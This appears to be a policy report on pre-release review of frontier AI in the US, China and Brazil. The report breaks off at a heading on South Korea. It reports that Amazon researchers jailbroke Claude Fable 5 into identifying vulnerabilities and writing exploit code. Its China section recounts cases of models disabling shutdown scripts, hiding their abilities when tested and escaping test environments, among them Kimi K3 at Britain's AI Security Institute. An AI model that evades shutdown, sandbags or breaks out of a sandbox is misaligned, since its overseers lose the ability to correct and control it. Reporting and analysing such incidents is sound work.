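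On 3 August, the White House declared the detailed framework finished but did not disclose the document, the metrics or the start date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, the Federation of American Scientists (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the threshold and applies it, so nobody outside can catch its mistakes. It proposed that federally funded research centres with security clearance do the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision, but conceded that this would take extra time.

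### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and was released to everyone, while Mythos has fewer and went only to vetted partners working on cyber defence. American and British government testers helped attack Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an order barring every foreign national from both models, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. Export law can treat giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even inside the country. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order gave no specific details of the national security concern. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so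 it switched off both models for everyone.

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon had found a jailbreak, a way round the safeguards. The researchers had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. Anthropic tested other models on the same tasks and reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable ones found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

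On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable returned on 1 July after an absence of about 19 days. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases but also refused more harmless coding requests. Anthropic said CAISI had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extremely strong.

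The United States lifted its export ban on Anthropic's models with conditions attached. Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the company had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on protocols for releasing future models. The White House also asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of government-approved partners. Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026) reports that OpenAI complied but objected to such a process becoming the long-term default. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he didn't mind extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

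### An improvised block against a rule known in advance

Anthropic shut off access on the same day as the June order, when a review with a 30-day timetable would have barely begun. If Amazon had found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, three weeks offline would have been a small sacrifice for safety. A government that relies only on checks before release will have no good way to respond when somebody finds a serious flaw afterwards.

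Export law was a poor way to deal with the jailbreak, though, because it depends on the user's nationality, and a jailbreak works equally well for an American criminal. If Anthropic had been able to check users' nationality, the order would have left the flaw open to every American customer while locking out its own foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed to fix it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on the nationality of AI users. Companies could spend a lot on such controls without making any model safer.

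The larger problem was that nobody had said in advance how severe a jailbreak must be to justify a shutdown. Anthropic argued that if narrow jailbreaks were enough, no developer could release anything, because every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to them. Anthropic has a stake in the outcome, and most of the public evidence about the jailbreak comes from it. But its comparison with weaker models is the right kind of test, because removing a new model protects very little if one already on sale can do the same thing.

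More testing before launch would not have settled the dispute, which was over how much one narrow failure mattered. Government testers had already seen Fable's safeguards. Anthropic has since proposed scoring jailbreaks on how much they add to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack they work for, how much skill they require, and how easily others could find them. Amazon's technique would score very low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. A published scale would let a developer predict the government's reaction and let a court check it.

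The episode also made it harder to call federal testing voluntary. Ten days before the ban, Trump had signed an order that disclaimed any mandatory approval before release. By the end of the month, Anthropic had promised the government expanded access before its most capable releases, and OpenAI was limiting its customers at the White House's request. Both companies say they support testing, so they might have agreed anyway. But developers deciding whether to join the federal framework now know that the government can shut off their best model at short notice.

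### What Congress is considering

Congress has passed none of the bills that would replace this arrangement. The furthest developed is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July. It covers developers training models above 10^26 operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new risk transparency, outside audit and incident reporting obligations on these developers. SB 53 deals mainly with transparency and incident reporting, and Illinois's SB 315 adds outside audits.

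This would suit technology companies that want one national rule. Their trade group CCIA estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but nearly all of that is extra tax revenue from the faster adoption that CCIA assumes. Supporters of state laws dislike even a temporary freeze. Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote Utah's failed bill, said of a three-year limit on state rules, "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). A safety group had already complained that an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

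On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a minimum, so stronger state laws would survive. She has not yet released the full text. Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) raises the difficulty that somebody has to decide which state laws count as stronger.

Representative Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act mostly covers models already in use. Developers would have to report incidents to the government and prepare responses ranging from slowing a system down to shutting it off, according to the Hungarian news site Mandiner. Lieu called it embarrassing that the Commerce Department had to use an export law to hold back Anthropic's models.

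The American AI Security Act comes closest to prior approval. Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, introduced it on 10 November. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a covered model, and information about its training and safety tests, before first releasing it or deploying it after a substantial change. The NSA would have 30 days to look for serious cyber, chemical, biological or radiological dangers, and could take 30 more. The developer could generally release the model only after following the NSA's recommendations, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

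That last provision means that an understaffed agency cannot hold up a model indefinitely by failing to answer, but such an agency may also let a dangerous model through. A 30-day wait for every covered model could delay the industry more in total than one 19-day ban, but developers could plan for it and do much of their own testing during that month. Frequent updates would be harder, because each substantial change would start a new 30-day wait.

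Anthropic has offered lawmakers its own draft bill, which would require developers to test their models, publish the findings and let independent evaluators review the models routinely, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. The government could block a release if it determined that the model imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or an AI beyond human control. These thresholds are close to those in California's definition of catastrophic risk, but California uses them to define what a developer has to assess, while Anthropic's draft would use them to decide when the government could block a release.

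A model that makes a cyberattack somewhat easier for thousands of people might never meet the "imminently" standard, because no official could point to an attack about to happen. If Anthropic's account of the Amazon jailbreak is accurate, the June order would clearly have failed this test. The company therefore wants the government to have a blocking power that it could rarely use.

The November elections improved the chances of some federal rule. Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so any mandatory review needs either Trump's signature or the support of a good number of Republicans.

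### The accord and the race with China

Trump responded to the summer's security incidents with a voluntary agreement. Technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, the day he made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The signatories promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press (2026) in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. By November the administration had not said how it would monitor the signatories.

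Trump also created a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, it has 120 days to report on AI risks, standards for advanced models and the consequences of excessive regulation, and it may consider a legal duty to tell the government about security breaches. Trahan complained that it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress.

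The administration argues for restraint on the grounds that America leads because it refuses to burden its developers, and that this lead matters for security as well as business. In the June order, Trump promised to deploy the best and most secure technology quickly to confront threats to the country. If a review holds back an American model that is good at finding software flaws, American hospitals and banks wait longer to repair theirs. By this argument, Chinese developers do not have to wait for Washington and can use any American delay to catch up.

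This argument is strongest against long or unpredictable reviews. Suppose, for illustration, that American models are six months ahead and each waits 30 days for release. Customers would see a lead of five months. That lead would not shrink further with each new model unless the delays also slowed research. The argument also depends on Chinese developers releasing freely, but they have to file with their own authorities.

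The June ban makes the argument harder to apply. According to Outlook Business, Washington was tightening its scrutiny of AI releases partly because it feared that military intelligence agencies in China or Russia could misuse the models. If an American model's safeguards fail, a hostile agency can use it as soon as it is on general sale. Checking the safeguards before release protects part of the lead that the administration wants to keep.

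Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for slowing AI development in an essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed putting external evaluators inside the laboratories, coordinating the industry's pace, and cooperating globally, according to *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026). Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it.

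Only the third step deals with China, and it is the step American companies can do least about. Coordination among American laboratories would slow them all together, so they would no longer fear losing to each other, but they would still fear losing to Alibaba or DeepSeek. Amodei's first step is much easier to defend on the administration's own terms, because evaluators already inside a laboratory can test a model while its developer finishes it. The weakness of this arrangement is that, as AP pointed out, the companies can limit the evaluators' access and dispense with their evaluations.

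## How does China's pre-release filing system work, and has it held back Chinese AI?

In China, a company must file a chatbot or an image generator with the state before offering it to the public, and it cannot launch until the regulator accepts the filing. By the end of October 2026, 1,245 services had completed the process. Chinese AI has boomed in the same years, but that doesn't show that checks before release are harmless to the industry, because the Chinese checks mainly concern the content chatbots produce, and some of the industry's biggest successes seem to fall outside them.

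### Which services have to file

China's filing system is based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, issued them with six other government bodies. Article 2 (国家互联网信息办公室, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*, 2023) applies the measures to anyone who uses generative AI to provide text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Providers whose services could shape public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the authorities.

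Companies, universities and research institutes are exempt if they develop or use generative AI without offering it to the Chinese public. A bank can give its staff an internal assistant, and a laboratory can train a model of any size, without filing. China's duties depend on who can use a model, while the EU's systemic-risk duties depend on how capable it is, so in China a modest public chatbot may need a filing when a far more capable model used only by its developer's researchers does not.

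The rules are less clear for open-weight models. The Measures apply to services that generate content for the Chinese public, and model weights generate nothing until someone runs them. Read literally, the Measures could allow a Chinese developer to publish its weights without filing and file only for the app it offers to Chinese consumers, though regulators might read the text more broadly. The Measures do not cover customers abroad on any reading.

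### How a filing moves through the state

According to *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for companies in Guangzhou from 广州市工业和信息化局, the provider assesses its own service and submits the filing to the CAC's office in its province, which passes it to the national CAC. If the filing succeeds, the CAC publishes the filing number online.

Companies that build a public app on somebody else's filed model go through a lighter procedure, called registration, which local offices handle. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) requires a provider that relies on a third party's foundation model to choose a filed one, so a start-up in Shenzhen can't build a public app on an unfiled American model. The requirements come from TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes as China's most influential AI standards body.

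China calls its procedure for large models a filing, but it works as prior approval for consumer services. The filing comes before launch, and a generative AI service can reach the mass public only once the regulator has approved it, according to Reuters, cited in Sostav's *Apple получила разрешение на запуск Apple Intelligence на iPhone в Китае*. The procedure looks milder on paper because the Measures refer to an older filing system for recommendation algorithms, which gives a company ten working days after its service starts to submit the paperwork.

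### A test of what the model says

Providers can base their assessments on a national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The State Administration for Market Regulation classes it as recommended, not mandatory. But its drafters meant it to support filing, testing and evaluation, so a provider that ignored it would be taking a risk. Its main numerical tests are these:

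| What the provider checks | Size of the check | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Each source of training data, before and after collection | A random sample | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items each for text, images, audio and video | 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
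| The model's answers | A bank of at least 2,000 questions on 31 risks | 90% free of all 31 risks |

Eight of the 31 risks are breaches of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, or promoting pornography. Nine concern discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are harms to individuals such as defamation and loss of privacy. The other two are inaccurate and unhelpful answers, which matter in fields such as medicine and finance.

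Providers also need two banks of at least 500 test questions each, one that the model must refuse to answer and one that it must not refuse. The second bank includes questions on China's political system, its history and its "heroic martyrs". Without it, a developer could pass by training its model to refuse every political question, which is easier than training it to give acceptable answers. Providers must update both banks monthly and a list of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords weekly.

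The 31 risks don't include offensive cyber capability, help with weapons, or loss of human control. A question about making nerve gas could still appear under terrorism or illegal content, but the model would pass by refusing to answer it. The 90% mark applies to the model's raw output, so a provider can't rely on a filter added afterwards, but refusals trained into the model still help it pass. Under the EU's Code of Practice, by contrast, testers work on a version of the model with few safeguards.

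A pass mark based on an average score also works better for censorship than for preventing catastrophes. If a tester asks all 2,000 questions and 50 are about terrorism, a model that answers all 50 terribly would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass. A regulator can tolerate that if the worst result is an offensive paragraph that it can order the company to delete, but it can't recall instructions for making a pathogen.

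In the 2024 version, TC260 told providers to pay close attention to long-term risks, be cautious about AI that might deceive people or replicate itself, and watch for models that could write malware or help create biological or chemical weapons. The requirements of the 2025 standard leave this passage out.

Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei Cloud, MiniMax and DeepSeek were among the organisations that drafted the standard, so developers know what the test will cover and had a chance to object to anything unworkable. In the introduction to its translation, CSET questions how far regulators can enforce the stricter measures, given the fierce competition and how quickly companies update their models.

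### More filings every year

The CAC's own totals have risen steeply:

| Period | Services newly filed | Total filed | Apps newly registered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 64 | 64 | – |
| 2024 | 238 | 302 | 105 |
| 2025 | 446 | 748 | 330 |
| January to October 2026 | 497 | 1,245 | 520 |

Cui (2025), *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, gives the CAC's figure for 2023. MLex gives the figures for 2024 and 2025 in *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) and *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026) gives the latest totals and notes that they count neither models nor companies.

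The number of services completing the filing process has kept rising, from about 20 a month in 2024 to about 50 in 2026, so the regulator is evidently not limiting filings to a fixed number a year. But it is hard to tell from these totals how long each company waits. If every filing took nine months and the number of applicants doubled each year, the CAC's notices would still show completed filings doubling each year.

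The published list also leaves out failed applications, so outsiders cannot work out a refusal rate from it. The 1,245 successful filings could have come from 1,300 applications or from 3,000. Companies that the CAC turned down have little reason to announce it, and others may have dropped products because they expected a refusal.

The best-documented delay is Apple's. According to Sostav, Apple began submitting parts of Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in early 2025. China suspended the review in June 2025, and the filing went through on 8 July 2026. To meet local requirements, Apple worked with Alibaba and Baidu, and Alibaba's Qwen model now supplies part of the service.

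Something about the product, or about Apple, probably caused the delay, rather than the underlying models. The approved iPhones carry separate filing numbers for two Alibaba models, which etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號* (2026) reproduces. Those numbers contain what look like dates in 2023 and 2024, so the regulator had apparently accepted both models before it paused Apple's review. Because Apple is a large American company, its experience is a poor guide to that of Chinese companies. Still, the case shows that the CAC can hold up a launch for a year, without a deadline like the one in the proposed American AI Security Act to force a decision.

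Filing doesn't keep every bad product off the market. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 non-compliant AI products, according to the law firm bulletin *人工智能月刊* (植德律师事务所, 2026). That is more than ten times the number of filed services. Some of these products may have broken other rules, but the CAC also relies on policing after launch.

### The boom in Chinese AI

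By most measures of activity, China's AI industry has done well since 2023. More than 700 million people in China used generative AI by mid-2026. DeepSeek, Moonshot and other Chinese developers have released several open-weight models with a trillion or more parameters, and Chinese teams made the top six models in a global ranking by number of calls, according to a China Internet Network Information Center report summarised in Lianhe Zaobao's *中国生成式AI用户突破7亿人 普及率超过五成* (2026).

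Chinese AI companies also raised about 250 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, 82% more than in the whole of 2025, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】中國生成式人工智能用戶規模突破7億人，普及率超50%* (2026), which cites the same source. The number of deals grew more slowly, so the average deal size more than doubled, to about 200 million yuan. Founders have not been put off either, as 55,000 new generative AI companies appeared in those six months, according to MLex's *China's generative AI startups rise 28% in first half of 2026*.

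The filing totals suggest that few of these new companies go through the process. Only about 1,000 services and apps completed a filing or registration in the first ten months of 2026. Most of the companies must be selling to businesses, still developing a product, or operating without having filed or registered.

The popularity of Chinese models doesn't show how close they are to the best American ones. A company may choose a Chinese open-weight model because it is cheap or can run on the company's own computers. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that advanced American models, including Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, might seriously endanger the computer systems China most depends on. He apparently takes the American models' lead in hacking seriously, though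 a security minister also has reasons to play up foreign threats.

Even so, Chinese models are capable enough to be worrying. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got past the barriers of a testing environment at Britain's AI Security Institute. None of the 31 risks in China's national standard would have led anyone to test for that.

As with Europe's lag, the effect of filing should be judged by how the gap has changed since the rules took effect. If the gap has narrowed since 2023, filing can't have severely slowed research. But Chinese companies might have narrowed it further, or earned more from their models, if they hadn't had to wait.

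### Why success doesn't prove that gates are harmless

The success of China's AI industry doesn't show that pre-release filing is harmless. Showing that would require a comparison with a China that had the same engineers, money and computers but no filing system. Nobody can observe that country, so the best one can do is ask what else has affected the industry, and in which direction.

State support could hide a cost of filing. Shanghai, for example, offers vouchers that help companies rent computing power, pay for calls to other companies' models, and buy training data, under 上海市经济和信息化委员会's *关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). If a voucher is worth more to a start-up than filing costs it, the start-up will grow anyway. A government that copied the filing system without the subsidies might get a worse result.

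I think the protected home market matters more, because it limits how much business a developer loses during a delay. Most foreign models, including OpenAI's and Google's, are officially unavailable in China. A Chinese developer that waits several months for approval loses sales, but its customers can't simply switch to ChatGPT, and its main competitors are other Chinese companies that have to go through the same procedure. A European developer waiting for approval would face American products already on sale, unless those products had to wait too.

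American export controls on advanced chips, by contrast, make computing power scarcer for Chinese laboratories, so any lag behind the United States may come from a shortage of chips rather than from the CAC's filing system. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) lists foreign export controls among the risks to China's AI supply chain. It would be a mistake to blame filing for the whole lag, just as it would be to credit it with the boom.

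The exemptions are the strongest reason to doubt that Chinese AI's success shows filing hasn't held it back. A developer can do research, sell to foreign customers and supply companies for internal use without waiting for approval of a public service in China. If open-weight releases are also outside the Measures, the global popularity of Chinese models is evidence about what happens without a filing requirement. Chinese developers can build a reputation abroad while they wait for a filing number for the domestic version of their app.

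Better evidence would come from comparing when the same developer launches the same model in different places. If Chinese companies regularly published weights or opened a foreign service months before releasing the domestic app, the gap would roughly measure the release delay. A researcher could also compare the number of new consumer products with the number of new business products, which face much looser rules, before and after August 2023. If consumer launches fell sharply and business launches did not, that would suggest the filing system was responsible.

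The Chinese record supports the view that an AI industry can grow very fast while its public chatbots need approval, as long as research and business sales are free to continue. It counts against the strongest American warnings about pre-release review, because Chinese developers face a check at home. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of reviewing every frontier model for cyber and weapons capability, since China has not run such a review through its filing system.

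### Large-scale risks in the 2026 framework

Chinese officials have been paying more attention to such dangers. According to The Straits Times, the 2024 edition of the AI Safety Governance Framework raised the possibility that a future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control. The 2025 edition added that this could follow a sudden leap in intelligence, and made preventing loss of control a principle of governance.

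TC260 released version 3.0 on 14 September 2026, under the CAC's guidance. It now treats some of these risks as having already happened, describing models that disabled scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities when they noticed a test, and broke out of a test environment into real outside systems to improve their scores. It also warns that AI lets people launch complex cyberattacks with instructions in ordinary language, and that an agent pursuing a legitimate task may start an attack by itself.

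The committee concedes that open-weight models, which Chinese developers specialise in, can lose their safeguards and can't be recalled. It also criticises closed models because outsiders can't easily audit their safety rules.

Version 3.0 is not binding in itself. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) says it aims to build consensus on AI safety and improve the response to risk, and ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) describes its measures as recommendations. Version 3.0 also makes promoting innovation its first priority. A developer that ignored its passages on loss of control would not lose its filing for that reason alone.

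The recommendations could still become obligations, since TC260 also oversees the standards that companies use to prepare their filings. In May, the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issued a policy that already requires developers of AI agents to improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour, according to The Standard's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. This duty is hard to breach because it sets no level that a company must reach. China has also begun drafting a mandatory safety standard for agents, which could set one.

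Making that standard a condition of filing would be the obvious next step and would bring large-scale risks into the pre-release check for the first time. The check would still miss the break-outs from test environments that TC260 describes, because an agent being tested inside a company is not yet a service for the Chinese public, so the 2023 Measures don't apply to it.

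## What would pre-release duties do in countries without a leading AI developer?

Most countries have no company that trains models near the frontier. If such a country required developers to assess the most capable models before release, the duty would fall mostly on foreign companies. It would affect local firms mainly as customers, if a model arrived late or not at all. Few of these countries have tried to impose such a duty. South Korea has a law in force. Brazil's Senate passed a bill in December 2024, but the lower house has not yet voted on it.

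### What twenty jurisdictions have written

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules of the European Union and nineteen other jurisdictions, including Britain, France, Japan, India, Brazil, Kenya and South Korea. It covers only jurisdictions where, by outside estimates, no locally based developer had trained a model with 10^26 FLOP or more by 30 July 2026. Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada fell below that threshold.

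Five researchers searched official sources for laws, bills, guidelines and strategies aimed at general-purpose AI or at dangers specific to it, such as loss of human control. They kept 101 documents and split them into provisions, usually one per section. For each provision they recorded whom it addresses, at what stage of a model's life it applies, and whether it is legally binding. They also noted the subjects on which a full search found nothing. Outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

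The totals are a poor measure of strictness because a long guideline adds more provisions to them than a short statute does. The team also took much of its framework from the EU AI Act, and acknowledges that this is partly why the EU looks the most complete.

Sixteen of the twenty countries have at least one provision on assessing systemic risk, but Chile's and Nigeria's are only in bills, and Germany's come only from EU law. Across the four subjects mapped (risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting), just 22% of provisions are in binding law.

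In the sample, only the EU, South Korea, Brazil and Australia have binding provisions on risk assessment. Brazil's apply to courts that adopt AI and to people who distribute synthetic campaign material, and Australia's apply to suppliers of internet services. Only the EU and South Korea therefore have a general law in force that requires model developers to assess risk.

Testing rules are even weaker. Of 136 provisions on testing models or checking claims about them, six are binding, and 90 rely at least partly on self-assessment. Most of those that require a safety test don't specify what result would count as a failure. Schwab and colleagues conclude that no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer, but their own detailed count includes Article 30 of South Korea's AI law as a binding evaluation provision that applies to the company that built the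 model. This is one article in one country, so it doesn't change the general picture much.

Stricter requirements appear mostly in bills. Kenya, Nigeria, Chile and Brazil have drafted mandatory assessment duties for developers, but none has enacted them. Two Chilean experts told the team they didn't expect their country's bill to advance in its present form, partly because the government that took office in March 2026 hasn't supported it.

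### Brazil's unfinished bill

Brazil's AI bill, PL 2338/2023, draws on the EU AI Act and stresses the country's technological sovereignty, according to the OECD's *Bill No. 2338 of 2023* (2026). A Senate committee approved a revised text on 5 December 2024, and the full Senate approved the bill five days later. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) analyses the committee's text. Zanatta and Rielli write for Data Privacy Brasil, a digital rights group that contributed to the original draft and campaigned for the law.

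The Brazilian committee's text defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on a model trained on large datasets that can do many kinds of tasks, including some that nobody designed it for. It defines systemic risk as potential significant harm from such systems, or from generative AI, to "individual and social fundamental rights". The EU also counts harm to fundamental rights, but it limits systemic risk to the most advanced models and presumes that models above a compute threshold pose it. Brazil's definition has no such cut-off. Schwab and colleagues found that only the EU and South Korea use a capability threshold or let an authority designate models.

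Under Brazil's AI bill, a company could carry out a preliminary assessment before release, which is a simplified self-assessment of its system's risk. If the system is high-risk, for example because it screens job applicants or helps doctors make diagnoses, the developer or the company using it must also analyse its impact on fundamental rights and plan how to reduce the harm. Companies may choose their own method, and later regulations would settle when they must show the result to the authority for their sector. The company would judge its own system in both cases. Schwab and colleagues also record that the bill contains mandatory assessment duties for developers and two provisions that apply before release.

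According to Brasil de Fato, Brazil's Senate dropped Article 31, which had put a duty on developers before commercial release. The rapporteur, Eduardo Gomes, removed it and several other passages to secure a deal between government and opposition, who were arguing over provisions against disinformation.

The law would not apply to "investigation, research, testing, and development" before a system reaches the market, as long as the work respects consumer, environmental and data protection law. A Brazilian university could train a model of any size without an assessment. Much like the EU's, the exemption also covers powerful models that a company uses only internally for research.

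The Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, received the bill on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). A special committee held 12 public hearings between May and September (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025). The Chamber's president, Hugo Motta, had planned to present the new text on 9 June 2026, but that day he postponed the vote because the text was unfinished and the Chamber first needed an agreement with the Senate (Lins, 2026, *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*).

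The Rio Times' automated newsroom checked the Chamber's record and reported in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026) that on 5 November the committee was still waiting for the opinion of its rapporteur, Aguinaldo Ribeiro. The bill returns to the Senate if the Chamber changes it. Most of the law would take effect 730 days after publication, so even if Congress finished in mid-2027, most duties would not apply until mid-2029.

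On 3 December the Chamber passed another bill, which would let Brazil's competition authority impose obligations on digital companies of "systemic relevance", as Jornal do Brasil's *Câmara aprova projeto que cria regras para big techs e mercado digital* (2026) reports. It is easy to confuse with this one, but "systemic relevance" refers to market power, not dangerous models.

### Whom the Brazilian bill would bind

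The usual complaint about the bill is that small firms couldn't afford to comply. In a column for the news site iG, Diniz and Redondo, an education entrepreneur and a law professor, argue that a multinational can absorb a compliance requirement in its legal budget, while the same requirement could prevent a five-person company from existing. They point out that 50% of large Brazilian companies use AI but only 15% of small ones do, a gap that a badly designed law could widen.

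Their argument is about compliance in general. Whether it applies to the systemic-risk rules depends on whether the five people would count under the text as developers, who market a system under their own name, or as "applicators", who use one.

| Company | Likely role in the committee's text | Could the systemic-risk rules reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Factory that uses a foreign chatbot | Applicator | Unlikely |
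| Start-up that sells a hiring tool built on a foreign model | Developer of a high-risk system | Unlikely, but it may have to do an impact assessment |
| Start-up that sells a general assistant under its own brand, built on a foreign model | Possibly the developer of a general-purpose system | Possibly |
| Foreign company that sells its own general-purpose model in Brazil | Developer | Yes, if Brazil can apply the law to it |

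The third row is a problem because the start-up markets what the bill defines as a general-purpose system, although it had no part in training the underlying model. It also couldn't easily test the model for dangerous abilities, because it has access only to the version with safeguards. The Rio Times reports that it isn't settled whether the bill applies to American developers. If it doesn't, the rules would bind OpenAI's Brazilian customers but not OpenAI, which is the opposite of what supporters of a systemic-risk duty want.

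Brazil's legislators could fix this by placing the duty on whoever trained the model and setting a clear minimum size, so that a five-person firm would know it was exempt without asking a lawyer. The competition bill already uses a similar approach. The authority can designate only companies that have at least R$50 billion in worldwide revenue and R$5 billion in Brazil, and that meet several other criteria.

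Industry groups have concentrated on other parts of the bill. In November 2024 the National Confederation of Industry persuaded the Senate's rapporteur to remove protections for workers, according to Zanatta and Rielli. The Minas Gerais industry federation, FIEMG (2025), praised the bill's rules on human oversight and noted that the bill would require full compensation for harm from systemic risks, whether or not the use was intentional. A manufacturer that uses a foreign model might welcome that rule if the developer has to pay, but would probably like it much less if it had to pay itself.

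In an amendment, Senator Laércio Oliveira objected to requiring both developers and users of AI to carry out impact assessments, which he thought would create excessive bureaucracy. He was writing mainly about high-risk systems, where his complaint has some merit because a Brazilian hospital and its software supplier could both end up assessing the same diagnostic tool. The committee's text adjusts each company's obligation to its role and lets companies ask one another for information, but trade secrets limit what they can get, so a foreign developer could refuse to explain its model.

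Start-ups have also complained about having no law. Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) warned that postponing the vote until after the elections left companies in a regulatory vacuum while the electoral court's rules on AI already applied. Jornal Empresas & Negócios (2026) argued that the bill in its current form could undermine the predictability it is meant to provide. These complaints are compatible, because a company can want a law and still prefer one that makes clear whether the company is covered.

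Digital rights groups deny that regulation and innovation are opposed. The Coalizão Direitos na Rede's *Nota Técnica • Projeto de Lei N° 2338/2023* (2023) described rules as a path to responsible use, scientific progress and a more productive public sector. Zanatta and Rielli add that risk-based rules can be lighter for small businesses. But the rights these groups care most about, such as human review of automated decisions, concern companies that use AI on people. Those rights may be a good reason to pass the bill, but they are little evidence about whether testing a general-purpose model before release would help Brazilian developers.

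Ribeiro wants to move risk classification from the law to the regulators. He told journalists that a technology could be high-risk today and not tomorrow, after testing and mitigation (Folha de Pernambuco, *Relator do projeto de IA propõe deixar classificação de risco de sistemas*). In November he again asked for rules that allow frequent updates, and mentioned fears in the American industry of losing control of AI (Correio Braziliense, *Regulação da IA é principal desafio, afirma Aguinaldo Ribeiro*, 2026). He has also said that Brazil "cannot lose this opportunity" in the digital economy (PB Agora, *Aguinaldo defende protagonismo do Brasil na nova economia digital*, 2026).

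Leaving the categories to regulators would let the rules keep up with fast-moving technology, but a start-up planning a product for 2029 would have to guess which category it will fall into. A possible compromise is for the law to define which developers can be subject to the duties and for regulators to update what those developers must test.

The copyright provisions may matter more to Brazilian model developers than the systemic risk provisions. Developers would have to publish a summary of the protected content they trained on and pay the rights holders, according to The Rio Times. The payments would take the developer's size into account. Most of these rules would take effect 180 days after the law is published, well before the rest of it, and the summary requirement would take effect immediately. If Brazilian companies later train fewer models, researchers will need to separate the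 effect of paying for data from the effect of assessing risk.

### South Korea's law

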